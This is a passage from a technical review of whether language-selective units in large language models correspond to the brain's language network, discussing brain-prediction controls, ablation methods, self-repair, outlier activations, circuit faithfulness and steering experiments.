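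AlKhamissi and colleagues avoided this mistake by keeping passages together, but other results from the reanalysis are relevant to their work. When Feghhi and colleagues also kept passages together, an untrained GPT2-XL predicted nothing beyond what sentence length and position in the passage predicted. An untrained network can encode both. Its first MLP shifts the average activation above zero, so the total over a sentence grows with every token, and the vectors that mark token positions are informative even when they are random.

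This seems to conflict with AlKhamissi and colleagues' 2024 finding that length and position explained only a small part of their correlations. Different methods may partly explain the conflict. Feghhi and colleagues summed activations over all tokens in a sentence, which makes sentence length easy to recover, and they measured explained variance instead of correlation.

For the trained GPT2-XL, Feghhi and colleagues added static word embeddings, which give a word the same vector in every context. The table shows how much of GPT2-XL's predictive power the simpler features could account for in the two experiments in the Pereira recordings.

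| Features | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence length and position | 39% | 61% |
| + static word embeddings | 81% | 90% |
| + word senses and syntax | 90% | 98% |

Most of the score therefore did not depend on combining words into sentences, which is what the language network supposedly does. GPT2-XL explained only 3% to 4% of the variance. Feghhi and colleagues warn that the gap between simple and complex features might be much larger in datasets with many hours of recordings per person.

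Their result suggests another explanation for the advantage of language-selective units. The localizer favors units that distinguish real words from invented ones, so these units may carry unusually concentrated information about words. They could then predict the language network better than random units do, even if they do nothing similar to it.

Later work has found the same pattern in other languages. In *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) used brain recordings from 112 people who listened to *The Little Prince* in Mandarin, English or French. Models predicted brain activity in all three languages, in largely the same areas. But the areas they predicted hardly changed from one layer to the next, and contextual representations did not consistently predict activity better than static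 word embeddings. Changes in the scores across layers also did not follow either the model's next-word surprisal or how far it had compressed its representations. Yang and colleagues think that models and brains probably share stable information about word meaning, which is compatible with quite different computations.

Learning a human language also appears to matter. *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* (Parra, 2025) compared 19 models trained on text with three similarly designed models trained on protein sequences. The text models predicted brain activity, even after the recordings were compressed to 50 dimensions, and the protein models did not. But the protein models may have failed simply because their activations barely differ from one English word to another.

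In *Language, Not Code Abstraction*, Parra (2026) used a better control. He trained 25 small GPT-2 models with the same tokenizer, five on English children's stories and twenty on different forms of computer code, and also tested three untrained copies. The scores below are average correlations between predicted and actual brain activity.

| Recordings | Untrained | Code | English |
|---|---|---|---|
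| Pereira (second experiment) | 0.064 | 0.069 | 0.122 |
| Tuckute | 0.274 | 0.266 | 0.325 |
| Blank | 0.040 | 0.049 | 0.054 |
| Fedorenko | 0.175 | 0.170 | 0.170 |

Models trained on English clearly outscored models trained on code in the first two rows, which are the two collections that AlKhamissi and colleagues used. They outscored untrained networks there by about as much, but that difference was not statistically significant after correction, probably because there were only three untrained networks. Even so, the untrained networks reached more than four fifths of the English models' score on the Tuckute recordings. Parra recommends reporting how much a model gains over an untrained copy, and does not take the gain from English as evidence of a mechanism that models share with people.

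### What similarity would have to show

Jia (2026), in *Do Language Models Align with Brains?*, sets out four requirements for a claim that a model and a brain are alike in more than their scores:

- The model must predict new recordings better than simple features do, and better than demanding controls such as the model's own activations shifted in time.
- It must reproduce the pattern of similarities between different parts of the brain, or between brains.
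- Removing a particular mechanism from the model's representation must reduce the prediction for the matching brain responses and not for others.
- The model must come reasonably close to the accuracy with which one brain recording predicts another.

Jia applied these tests to three collections of recordings from people listening to natural speech or watching films. A model beat the simple features in 196 of 414 comparisons, but never also beat the strictest control. No comparison met any of the other requirements. The procedure can detect real similarity, since it succeeded on artificial data with a planted signal, and repeated recordings from one collection met the requirement about patterns. In another collection, even human brains did not match each other well enough to pass, so a model's failure on those recordings means little. Jia does not present the results as a verdict on language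 models in general.

To adapt these tests to localizers, one would start with an untrained copy of the model. After accounting for sentence length, position and static word embeddings, the trained model's language-selective units should predict activity in the language network better than the units that the same localizer selects in the copy. They should also predict the language network better than the theory of mind network, while units selected by the false-belief contrast should predict the theory of mind network better.

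Passing this test would show that the units and the brain network carry similar information, but not that they share a function. An outdoor thermometer predicts how many people are wearing coats because both depend on the weather, but it doesn't keep people warm as coats do. A unit's function depends on what it contributes to the model's output, which researchers can determine only by changing the unit and observing the effect.

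## Necessity and what ablating the selected units shows

When AlKhamissi and colleagues disabled the language-selective units of ten models, the models did much worse on tests of language. But selectivity and necessity are separate properties, and the damage from an ablation also depends on factors unrelated to selectivity, such as the value that replaces a disabled unit's activation. The drop in performance therefore does not establish that a model needs these units for language because they are selective for it.

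### Selective units and necessary units

Disabling selective units may not harm the model, because it may not need them. A localizer can also miss units that the model does need, because those units may not be selective. These two possibilities are easy to confuse, and a toy model with three units shows how each can arise.

The model has to recognise English text. Units A and B are both 1 for English and 0 for any other language, while unit C is 1 for every text. The model outputs "English" if A + B + 2C is greater than 2.

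| Units set to zero | Total for English | Total for other languages | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 2 | Always correct |
| A | 3 | 2 | Always correct |
| A and B | 2 | 2 | Never answers "English" |
| C | 2 | 0 | Never answers "English" |

A localizer that contrasts English with other languages would select A and B. Unit A is perfectly selective, but the model still works without it if B is intact, so the first claim fails. The localizer would not select unit C, which has a contrast of zero, but the model fails when C is zero, so the second claim fails too. Necessity can also belong to a set of units, since the model fails if A and B are both zero but not if only one of them is.

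### What replaces the missing value

Whether unit C counts as necessary depends on the kind of ablation. Its average over many texts is 1, so mean ablation would leave it at 1 and the model would still be correct. Zero ablation shows that the model relies on C having its usual value. Only the mean ablation result is relevant to whether C is involved in recognising English, because it shows that C carries no information about the language of the text.

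A third method, activation patching, replaces a unit's value with the value it has on another input. To study subject-verb agreement, a researcher might run the model on "The keys on the cabinet" but give some units the values they take for "The key on the cabinet". If the model now gives "is" a higher probability than "are", those units carry information about whether the subject is plural.

How far each method moves a unit depends on its average activation μ and its standard deviation σ. The average squared change is

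- μ² + σ² for zero ablation,
- σ² for mean ablation,
- 2σ² for patching from an unrelated text.

If a unit has an average of 40 and a standard deviation of 2, zero ablation typically changes its value by about 40, mean ablation by 2 and patching by 2.8. Zero is 20 standard deviations from this unit's average, so the model has probably never processed such a value. During training, the later components adjusted to values in the high thirties and low forties, and nothing determined what they should do at zero. Hanna and colleagues warn about this unfamiliar state.

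Mean ablation can also create states that don't normally occur in the model. If a unit's value is always close to −3 or +3, its average can be 0, a value it never takes. Patching in values from another text avoids this for each single unit, although those values may still be inconsistent with the rest of the model's activations. The result also depends on which text is used, so researchers need to try several.

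Morcos and colleagues found that mean ablation did more harm than zero ablation in image-recognition networks. This is probably because their networks replaced negative activations with zero. A unit in such a network may output zero for most images, so zero is a more typical value for it than its mean. Units in a language model's residual stream have no such default value.

### The dispute over vision networks

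Researchers first argued about whether a unit's selectivity is related to its importance in work on image recognition. In 2018, Morcos and colleagues trained three kinds of network: a small one on handwritten digits, an 11-layer one on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes), and a 50-layer one on ImageNet (1,000 classes). They disabled one unit at a time and compared the increase in error with the unit's selectivity index. In the last two networks, a "unit" was a whole feature map, which is one detector applied at every position in the image.

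A unit's selectivity was a poor guide to its importance. In the digit network, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the harm from ablating it was 0.095, and many highly selective units hardly mattered. In the CIFAR-10 networks the correlation was −0.428, so more selective units tended to matter less. Most of that negative correlation came from the early layers, and there was no relationship in later layers. The researchers concluded that studying networks by focusing on their most selective units could be misleading.

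Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that overall accuracy was the wrong thing to measure. One of their networks sorted photographs into 365 kinds of place and had a unit that responded to beds. Disabling it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and by 15 for bedrooms. Disabling another unit, which responded to waterfalls, lowered accuracy on waterfalls by 50 points. A loss of 23 points in one class out of 365 changes overall accuracy by only 0.06 points, so it is easy to miss in the overall figure.

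Disabling almost any unit will produce a large drop in performance on the worst affected of 365 classes, if only by chance. Zhou and colleagues controlled for this by randomly rotating the coordinates of a layer and disabling one of the new directions instead of a unit. The largest drop in any class was smaller for these random directions than for the real units. They also used a classifier to predict which class would be most affected by disabling a given unit. Using only the units' selectivity for each class, it was right 38% of the time on networks it had not been trained on.

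Two of the original researchers returned to the question in *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (Barrett, Morcos and Macke, 2018). They accepted that selectivity was related to the largest loss in any single class, but the correlation was only about −0.22. Some highly selective units were critical for one class, but many were unimportant. The total size of a unit's weights was a better predictor than selectivity, as engineers have also found when removing units to shrink networks.

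The two sets of results are compatible, as Zhou and colleagues pointed out, because a selective unit can matter a great deal for a narrow task and very little for average performance. Tests on language models should therefore match the contrast used to select the units. Someone who localizes units for subject-verb agreement should test agreement, because an average over many language tasks might show no effect.

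Ablation cannot show whether a network had to become selective in the first place. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, addressed this by changing how networks learn. Training normally minimises a measure of error, called the loss. They used

loss = usual loss − α × average selectivity index

A negative α penalizes selectivity in the network's units, and a positive α rewards it. In an 18-layer network trained on Tiny ImageNet, another set of small photographs, an α of −1 lowered the average selectivity index from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6%. A 20-layer network trained on CIFAR-10 could lose about 60% of its selectivity with no drop in accuracy, and 95% with a drop of about two percentage points. Even small rewards for selectivity lowered accuracy, and the strongest reward reduced it to about 25% on Tiny ImageNet.

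The penalty might only have shifted selectivity from individual units to combinations of units. Leavitt and Morcos therefore searched for the most selective combinations, and found that the penalty had reduced selectivity there too.

These experiments show that a network can learn to classify images with units that are much less selective, but not that an ordinary network can do without the selective units it already has. AlKhamissi and colleagues' claim is about trained models, so ablation remains the relevant test.

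### Redundancy and self-repair

If disabling a unit does no harm, the unit may be irrelevant or the model may have a substitute for it. In the toy model, the substitute is a duplicate that was already working before the unit was disabled. Leavitt and Morcos warn that a property can be critical to a network and still seem unimportant in tests of single units, because several units share it. Disabling the top 1% of units at once, as a localizer does, partly avoids this problem, but only if the duplicates are selective enough to be in that 1%.

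A language model can also compensate during the ablation itself. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied a model with 7 billion parameters as it completed factual statements, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. They measured the importance of each attention layer in two ways:

- The direct effect is how much the layer's own output adds to the score of the model's preferred next word. They found it by passing that output straight to the model's final step, which turns the residual stream into scores for words.
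- The total effect is how much that score falls when they replace the layer's output with its output on other prompts. They used 15 other prompts each time, because the results varied a good deal from one to the next.

For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. It should have been at least as large, since an ablation removes the layer's own contribution and may also disrupt later layers that depend on it. In one example, ablating the attention in layer 18 made the attention in layer 20 contribute much more. Some later MLP layers that had been lowering the preferred word's score now lowered it less.

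Suppose an attention layer adds 5 points to the score of "baseball" and a later MLP subtracts 2. When a researcher ablates the attention layer, a second attention layer adds 2 extra points and the MLP subtracts only 1. The score falls by 5 − 2 − 1 = 2 points, so the ablation understates the layer's contribution in the intact model by more than half. McGrath and colleagues named this compensation the Hydra effect, and it is usually incomplete.

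The result surprised the researchers because the model had not been trained to cope with damage. It was trained without dropout, which disables random units during training and so encourages a network to develop backups.

Layers also counteract each other without any ablation. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) used cosine similarity to compare what successive layers add to the residual stream over about 100,000 tokens. Cosine similarity is 1 for two contributions in the same direction, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. In five of seven model families, neighbouring layers averaged about −0.2. If the two contributions are equally large, the second layer cancels about a fifth of what the first added. GPT-2 and Phi did not show this pattern, and it developed during training in the OLMo models. Changing the strength of a layer's contribution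 made the next layer adjust its correction to match.

Patrawala and colleagues suggest that layers produce candidate features and the next layer removes the inappropriate ones, which is one reason a selective unit may be unnecessary. A unit in layer 12 could respond strongly to sentences because of a feature that layer 13 mostly removes. A localizer that records layer 12 would select this unit, but ablating it might change little, partly because layer 13 would have less to remove.

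A patient's recovery from a small lesion in the language network resembles self-repair in a language model, but recovery takes time and may involve learning. The model's weights stay fixed during an ablation, and its later layers compensate within a single pass because they respond to whatever is in the residual stream. In both cases, a lack of harm is weak evidence that the missing part did nothing.

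### The outlier-unit objection

Severe damage can be misleading too. In every layer, a few units have activations far larger than the rest, up to 20 times as large according to Hanna and colleagues. Models are so sensitive to these outlier units that just storing their values less precisely can ruin performance. Hanna and colleagues argue that methods based on differences in activation tend to pick such units because of their size. So AlKhamissi and colleagues may have selected outliers and, by setting them to zero, broken the models in a way that has little to do with language.

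The first step of this argument omits a condition. A unit's *t* does not depend on the scale of its activations, so an outlier is selected only if it responds reliably more strongly to sentences than to non-words.

That could easily happen, though. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) cites earlier work that traces outliers to token frequency, and the fragments of an invented word are rarer than ordinary words. An outlier whose size depends on frequency could therefore have a high *t* for reasons unrelated to grammar or meaning. The largest outliers also usually occur at the first token of a text. The localizer records only the last token, but an ablation normally disables a unit at every token. A unit could therefore have an ordinary activation where the localizer measures it and a very large one at the start of the text.

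A unit's size affects how much damage ablating it does. Zero ablation changes a unit by roughly its usual value, so zeroing an outlier 20 times the typical size removes 20 times as much as zeroing a typical unit. Ablation also affects the other units indirectly, because most current models divide every number in the residual stream by the stream's overall size (the root mean square) before a component reads it. Suppose 4,095 units have a magnitude of 1 and one outlier has a magnitude of 20. Setting the outlier to zero makes all the other units about 5% larger after the division. If the outlier had a magnitude of 200, the others would become more than three times as large, and later layers would receive distorted input whatever the text was about.

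Outliers in real models may be like unit C in the toy model, necessary but uninformative. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* describes an attempt to make them unnecessary by giving small models a separate, protected channel for the answer. The models rebuilt the outlier inside that channel, always in the same position and at the first token, which suggests it serves some function.

The published ablations of language-selective units are as consistent with the objection as with a language network. The random units came only from those the localizer had not selected, so if it had selected all the important outliers, no random draw could have included one. The uneven results for the smallest ablation are also consistent with the objection, since the 46 units whose removal badly impaired Gemma-2B may have included a few exceptional ones.

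*Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) argues that researchers too often assume that a property of single neurons matters to the network, without stating what result would prove them wrong. Such a result is easy to state here. A researcher would measure the size of every unit's activation at every token position on ordinary text, list the outliers, and count how many are in the language-selective set. She would then ablate the outliers in that set and the rest of the set separately. If ablating the rest still ruined the model's grammar, the objection would fail. If only ablating the outliers did, the "language network" would appear necessary only because it includes a few units that the model needs for everything.

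Hanna and colleagues did not run this check, and no published study seems to have run it since. They have offered a plausible alternative explanation but have not demonstrated an error.

### A partial reply from the grammar units

The most relevant evidence so far comes from Kryvosheieva and colleagues, who ablated the grammar units they had localized. They zeroed the top 1% of units, and also tried other numbers of units and another replacement value. The table shows the average drop in accuracy on held-out sentence pairs, in percentage points, across seven models and 67 points of grammar.

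| Ablation | Selected units | Random units | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% of units, set to zero | 5.3 | 1.0 | 4.4 |
| 1% of units, set to zero | 7.6 | 1.7 | 5.9 |
| 5% of units, set to zero | 15.2 | 12.7 | 2.5 |
| 1% of units, set to an average | 7.9 | 5.8 | 2.1 |

Ablating the selected units did more harm than ablating random ones in every row. The contrast used to select them also makes outliers a less likely explanation, because a grammatical sentence and its ungrammatical partner contain nearly the same tokens. If a model's outliers had a high *t* whatever the contrast, they should have been selected for all 67 points of grammar, but no unit in any model was.

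However, the Gemma unit that was in 52 of the 67 selections comes close, and Gemma also lost the most, 20.9 points on average. Mistral lost 12.7, and the other five models lost between 0.8 and 5.5. Without Gemma and Mistral, the average loss falls from 7.6 points to 3.9. It would be worth knowing how large that unit is and how much of Gemma's loss remains when it is not ablated.

The mean ablation in the last row of the table would answer the objection better if each unit had been set to its own average, which is gentler on outliers. Kryvosheieva and colleagues instead describe computing a single average over all units in all layers and giving every ablated unit that value. In five of the models this average was almost exactly zero, and the losses from the two methods correlated at 0.99 or higher. For those models, the experiment mostly repeats the zero ablation, since an outlier with a usual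 value of 40 would end up near zero either way.

The shared average also explains why ablating random units appears so harmful in that row. If the five models with an average near zero gave about the same results as before, the rise in loss from 1.7 to 5.8 points must come from the other two, GPT2-XL and Gemma, which would have lost about 14 points more each. In GPT2-XL, the average was often well away from zero, so the procedure set random units to a value that many of them seldom take. Setting each unit to its own average, or patching it, would test the objection much better.

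### Choosing units for comparison

Ablating random units shows how much losing a given number of units harms the model. It is a weak control for anything else, because the selected units differ from random ones in more than selectivity.

The selected units cluster in certain layers, while random ones are spread over the whole model. Morcos and colleagues found that ablations did more harm in early layers than in later ones in all three of their networks. In a language model, damage to an early layer can affect everything that follows, but more layers remain that can compensate for it. Ablating the selected units could therefore do more harm than ablating random ones because of which layers they are in.

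The selected units may also repeat the same coordinate of the residual stream across layers. A random 1% of the units in a model with 32 layers and 4,096 coordinates would touch about 1,130 different coordinates, most of them in only one layer. A selected set of the same size might consist of 100 coordinates, each in about 13 layers. If those layers are consecutive, ablation at the next layer removes anything that one layer writes back into a coordinate, so the model has less chance to recover.

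Outliers also make random controls erratic. Suppose the same 32-layer model has two outlier coordinates, which gives 64 outlier units. A random 1% of all units would include at least one outlier 47% of the time, and a random 5% would include one 96% of the time. With only three or four random draws, the average depends heavily on whether any draw includes an important outlier. This could partly explain why the damage from random ablation in Kryvosheieva and colleagues' study rose from 1.7 points at 1% to 12.7 points at 5%, although ablating five times as many ordinary units would also do more harm.

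A better control would match each selected unit with an unselected unit from the same layer. The two should have a similar average magnitude for zero ablation and a similar standard deviation for mean ablation, since these determine how far ablation moves their activations. If ablating the selected units still did more harm, neither depth nor activation size could explain the difference. Some outliers will have no match because no other unit in the layer has activations as large. These would be best left out of both sets and ablated separately. Kryvosheieva and colleagues don't describe any such matching.

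Another approach is to control where the lesion falls. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) disables weights instead of units and selects them proportionally from every layer and component, so that no single layer takes most of the damage. It also compares the intact model with one that has lost random weights. Proportional selection rules out damage to one critical layer as an explanation, but not differences in size. It would also dilute the effect of a function that is concentrated in a few layers.

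### Attention, MLP neurons and block outputs

The harm also depends on which numbers count as units. A block output is a running total, so setting one of its coordinates to zero also erases what all the earlier layers have added to it. If a coordinate has a value of 3.0 when it enters layer 10 and that layer adds 0.2, zeroing the block output removes 3.2, while zeroing the layer's own contribution removes 0.2. Block-output ablations are therefore likely to cause more general damage, even when the units are chosen at random.

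*A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* compares ablating units in different parts of small 12-layer models trained on English and one other language. For each point of grammar, the study set the top 5% of units to zero and compared the loss of accuracy on English grammar with the loss from ablating random units, using five random draws. Ablating selected units inside the attention and MLP components together lowered accuracy by about 3%, against less than 1% for random units, and the attention units had a slightly larger effect. Ablating selected block outputs also lowered accuracy, but hardly more than ablating random ones.

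This seems to count against the block outputs that AlKhamissi and colleagues used, but the size of the ablation may explain part of the result in the small models. Kryvosheieva and colleagues also found little difference between ablating selected and random block outputs at 5%, but at 1%, ablating the selected ones did more than four times as much harm.

The order changed when the researchers put a translation of the grammatical sentence, in the model's other language, before each test sentence. Ablating selected block outputs now reduced performance by nearly 5%, more than ablating the attention and MLP units did. The authors attribute this to self-repair, in which later layers compensate for damage to earlier ones. With a translation in front, the localizer selected units mostly in the last layers, leaving no later layers to compensate. This is plausible, but they did not test it, and random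 block-output ablations also became more harmful. Self-repair would explain that only if the random units also came from the last layers, and the authors do not say whether they did. The models may instead be more fragile when a sentence in another language precedes the test sentence.

Their most persuasive evidence compares the harm from ablation with and without the translation across 15 languages. The translation made the attention units more important to accuracy for languages similar to English. It made them less important for dissimilar languages, presumably because those units were also introducing misleading patterns from the other language. In the models that had started learning English last, this change had a correlation of −0.73 with a language's distance from English, while the MLP units showed no such relationship. General damage to the model would be unlikely to produce an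 effect that depends on the other language and appears only in the attention units.

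## Sufficiency and whether the selected units can do the task

An ablation that ruins a model's grammar shows that the model needs the ablated units, but they may be only a small part of the mechanism. To test whether a set of units is sufficient for a task, researchers have to keep that set and neutralise everything else. Neuroscientists cannot do this in people, since no patient has lost everything except the language network.

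Whether the selected units can do the task in a model depends on how researchers neutralise the other units. In the toy model that recognises English, units A and B are 1 only for English, unit C is always 1, and the model answers "English" if A + B + 2C is greater than 2. The table shows what the model does when only some units keep their own values.

| Units kept | Others set to zero | Others patched from a text of the opposite kind |
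|---|---|---|
| C | Never answers "English" | Always wrong |
| A and B | Never answers "English" | Always correct |
| A and C | Always correct | Always answers "English" |

Zeroing C breaks the model, but C cannot do the task alone. A localizer would select A and B, which can do the task only if C keeps its usual value, as it does under patching. A and C can do the task only if B is zeroed, because patching gives B a value computed from the wrong text.

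The ablations by AlKhamissi and colleagues tested only whether the selected units are necessary. Testing sufficiency by keeping the language-selective 1% of block outputs and zeroing the other 99% would erase nearly everything the model has computed about its input, so almost any set of that size would fail. Patching is a fairer test, and most research on circuits relies on it.

### Circuits and faithfulness

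A circuit is a small part of a model that reproduces the model's behaviour on a task when everything else is neutralised. Researchers usually describe the model as a graph whose nodes are attention heads (the separate parts of an attention layer) and MLPs. An edge connects each node to every later one that takes its output as input, and a circuit is a subset of these edges.

To test a circuit, researchers run the model on a clean input, such as "The keys on the cabinet", and patch every edge outside the circuit with its value for a corrupted one, such as "The key on the cabinet". If the circuit is missing an important edge, the model shifts from "are" towards "is". Faithfulness measures how much of its normal behaviour survives:

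faithfulness = (circuit score − corrupted score) / (full score − corrupted score)

Suppose the score is the probability of plural verbs minus that of singular verbs. The full model scores 0.80 on the clean input and −0.70 on the corrupted one, and the circuit scores 0.575. The circuit's faithfulness is (0.575 + 0.70) / (0.80 + 0.70), or 0.85. A value of 1 means the circuit matches the full model. The value can exceed 1 because a circuit may leave out edges that work against the right answer.

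### Ten tasks in five models

Hanna and colleagues used circuits to look for a language network in five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen, Mistral and OLMo families. They tested five formal tasks, which depend on the forms and meanings of words, and five functional tasks, which require using language to reason or recall facts.

| Formal tasks | Functional tasks |
|---|---|
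| "The keys on the cabinet" → are | "Alice and Bob went to the store. Then Alice gave a bottle of water to" → Bob |
| "Maria said that" → she | Say which object is in a given box |
| "The customer that the managers liked has" → never (not "ever") | Say what colour an object in a list is |
| "Roses are a type of" → flower | "The war lasted from the year 1842 to the year 18" → 43 or higher |
| "First, there was one trult. Now there are two" → trults | "France, whose capital," → Paris |

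Testing each edge separately would take one run of the model per edge, so the researchers estimated each edge's importance by multiplying the difference between its clean and corrupted values by the sensitivity of the score to that edge. They ranked the edges by the size of this estimate and kept the fewest top-ranked edges that gave a faithfulness of at least 0.85. The resulting circuits averaged 0.71% of a model's edges for subject-verb agreement and 3.00% for the coloured objects task.

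If models had a language network like the brain's, the circuits for formal tasks should share many edges with one another and few with the circuits for functional tasks. Hanna and colleagues measured overlap as the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. They also measured cross-task faithfulness by running the circuit for one task on another task. The table gives the medians.

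| Pair of tasks | Overlap | Cross-task faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Two formal tasks | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Two functional tasks | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| One of each | 0.11 | 0.01 or 0.05, depending on the direction |

With an overlap of 0.15, two circuits of 100 edges share about 26 edges, and with 0.11 they share about 20. Both overlaps are far above the 0.01 or so expected for two random circuits that each contain 2% of the edges. But formal tasks share hardly more edges with one another than other pairs of tasks do, so there is no sign of a common set of edges specific to formal tasks.

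All the circuits share a backbone of edges between MLPs that runs through the whole depth of the model. Excluding it shrank the circuits by half or more but lowered the median overlap only from 0.11 to 0.10. Functional tasks are usually posed in words, so the researchers also considered whether functional circuits contain formal ones, and found that they generally do not. Arithmetic and repeating a random token, two functional tasks without any language, overlapped with the formal tasks about as much (0.09 on average) as other functional tasks did.

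Cross-task faithfulness, which is how well one task's circuit performs another task, gives some support to a division between formal and functional tasks. When Hanna and colleagues grouped tasks by which circuits performed them best, all five formal tasks fell into one group, separate from the functional ones. The division was clearer when they built circuits from whole components, or from single numbers in the components' outputs, instead of edges. They argue that cross-task faithfulness is a good measure of similarity because an important edge affects it more than a trivial one. But the typical formal circuit recovers only 11% of the performance on another formal task, compared with the 85% required on its own. This suggests that formal tasks use loosely related mechanisms that share some important parts, rather than one network that handles all of them.

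These results do not directly contradict the language network of AlKhamissi and colleagues. "The keys on the cabinet" and "The key on the cabinet" are both ordinary English. Any machinery that responds identically to both has the same values in both runs, so it keeps working even when it is outside the circuit, as unit C does in the toy model. It could be essential to all ten tasks and appear in none of their circuits, yet the contrast between sentences and non-words could well select it. Low overlap between formal circuits is therefore evidence against a single mechanism for choosing the right word form, but not against units that process English in general.

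### One task, many circuits

Low overlap is also weak evidence of separate mechanisms, because very different circuits can do the same task. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2 for circuits that could complete sentences like the one about Alice and Bob, penalising the reuse of edges already found. Two of the circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges, shared only 96 edges, an overlap of 0.04. Both chose the right name every time, even with all other edges set to zero.

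When the researchers removed either circuit from the model, accuracy fell to about 46%, which is no better than guessing between the two names. This is odd, because the model without the first circuit still contained 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 edges. Either the 96 edges the circuits share are vital, or a circuit that works alone can fail when other edges are active. Hanna and colleagues describe circuits as both necessary and sufficient, but faithfulness tests only whether they are sufficient. A circuit may not be necessary if the model contains an alternative to it.

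Circuits for the same task can differ even when researchers don't try to make them differ. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for copying a sequence of tokens, using five small models and varying only how common the tokens were. Edges found only with rare tokens also helped with common ones, and vice versa, even though the circuits looked specialised for one or the other. The edges shared by most conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in all but the smallest model. A smaller experiment on subject-verb agreement gave similar results. This supports Hanna and colleagues' view that testing what a circuit can do is more informative than counting its edges.

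According to *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026), the method that Hanna and colleagues used finds noticeably different circuits when given a new sample of the same kind of sentence. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) attributes part of this instability to real differences in an edge's importance from one input to the next, and suggests that a stable core may remain among the most important edges. It would help to know how much two circuits for the same task overlap when they come from different examples. An overlap of 0.15 between two formal tasks would be substantial if that figure were 0.3, but small if it were 0.9.

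Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found that seemingly minor changes to the ablation method have a large effect on faithfulness scores. *CircuitKIT* (2026) reports scores for twelve circuits from several model families. With patching, all of them scored at least 0.91. When everything outside the circuit was set to zero instead, the scores ranged from 0.24 to 1.00. The circuits with low scores may resemble A and B in the toy model, which carry all the relevant information but rely on a third unit having its normal value.

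Circuits are still not arbitrary. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports that they vary less across reasonable choices of method than random circuits of the same size do, with an instability of 0.27 compared with 0.42.

### Activating a neuron or a direction

Another kind of experiment leaves the whole model running and tests whether activating something inside it is enough to produce a behaviour. Success here shows less than a circuit's success, because the activation may only trigger a behaviour that the rest of the model produces.

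*When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* compares two ways of making a model write about a concept such as Paris. One is to clamp the MLP neuron most selective for the concept, which means holding it at a fixed value. This made the output worse without bringing in the concept. The other is to add a direction to the residual stream. The researchers averaged the stream over sentences about Paris, subtracted its average over neutral sentences, and scaled the result to length 1. They then changed the stream from *h* to

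*h* + *c* × (length of *h*) × direction

where *c* sets the strength. Without steering, Llama-3.1-8B began a story about a woman looking out at her garden. With the Paris direction at a strength of 0.2, she looked out at a Parisian street and the Eiffel Tower. Directions made models favor the intended concept over a paired one, such as Tokyo, in all 17 models.

One neuron may be too few if concepts are spread over many units, although a single MLP neuron writes to many coordinates of the residual stream through its output weights. The neuron may also have failed because a neuron that responds to Paris does not necessarily cause the model to write about Paris. Or it may have been a poor choice, since the selectivity of such neurons fell by about two thirds on held-out data. The last two explanations are relevant to localizers, which also choose units by how they respond and not by what they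 cause.

Adding the Paris direction at a strength of 0.35 made the model write "Parisian Parisian Parisian Parisian". This looks much like the repetition that followed when AlKhamissi and colleagues ablated language-selective units, although here the researchers removed nothing from the model. Repetitive text is therefore probably a general symptom of a disturbed model rather than a specific sign that it has lost its language units.

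### Patching illusions

An intervention can also produce the right behaviour by a route that the model never normally uses. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) illustrates this with a network that copies its input. The network has three hidden units, whose values for an input *x* are *x*, 0 and *x*, and its output is twice the second unit plus the third. The first unit has no connection to the output. The second is dormant, meaning that it could affect the output but is 0 for every input.

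Suppose the input is 2 and a researcher patches in information from a run with an input of 6. Patching the third unit changes the output to 6, because that unit carries the signal. Patching the direction that combines the first two units equally also changes the output to 6, although neither of these units helps to produce the output in normal use. The first unit differs by 4 between the runs and the second does not differ at all, so the patch adds 2 to each. The hidden values become 4, 2 and 2, and the output is 2 × 2 + 2 = 6.

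Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2, on sentences like the one about Alice and Bob. They trained a direction to have the desired effect on the output, and measured how far each patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name. Patching a whole MLP layer increased the preference by 8%, while patching one trained direction within that layer reduced it by 46.7%. When they removed the part of the direction that had no connection to the output, the reduction fell to 13.5%. A direction trained in the residual stream kept nearly all of its effect in the same test, and they accept that one as genuine.

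Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that this definition of an illusion also covers sensible explanations, and attribute the examples to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) suggests that training is a large part of the problem. It studies directions that change the output more than the whole state does. The effects of the parts approximately add up to the effect of the whole, so if one part has an effect of 3 and the whole has an effect of 1, the rest must contribute about −2. Training that always rewards a larger effect selects for such parts. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained directions to match the effect of the whole state, most of the excess disappeared.

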